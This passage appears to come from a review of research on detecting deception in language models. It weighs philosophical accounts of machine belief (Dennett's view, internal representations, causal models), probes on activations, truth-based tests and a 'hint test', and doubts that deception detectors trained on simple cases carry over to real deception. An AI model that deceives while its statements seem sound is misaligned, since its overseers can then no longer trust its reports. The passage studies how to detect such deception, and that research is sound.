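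Smith and colleagues take their account of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. This often works with animals, because we know roughly what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't believe there is food in it. It is less clear what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its only actions in a conversation are its statements. Smith and colleagues therefore expect clearer evidence from agents that use tools, whose actions can contradict what they write.

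Other philosophers require an internal state that represents the believed proposition, and on that view a probe would be more direct evidence. Friedl and colleagues avoid choosing between these accounts by treating an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. But they ask what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in that model.

We can also judge a reporter without appealing to beliefs. Evans and colleagues preferred to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true, and the objection doesn't affect tests of accuracy. The hint test doesn't need beliefs either, since it depends only on what the model would have answered without the mark. But where nobody can check the facts, we can't use truth to tell a good report from a bad one, and we again have to ask what the reporter represents.

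Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to real deception, but they object that nobody can yet demonstrate it. Attributing a belief to a model also seems reasonable when different kinds of evidence agree. Suppose a model writes as though the user were female, completes a prepared sentence in a way that implies the same, and has activations from which a probe can read that fact. It would be strange to insist that the model lacks this information.

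The network in the grid room provides much less evidence, because it only outputs one of two sentences and takes no separate action to compare with them. A probe might show that it had the information needed to choose the right sentence. But calling this information a belief probably would not help anyone predict what the network does next.
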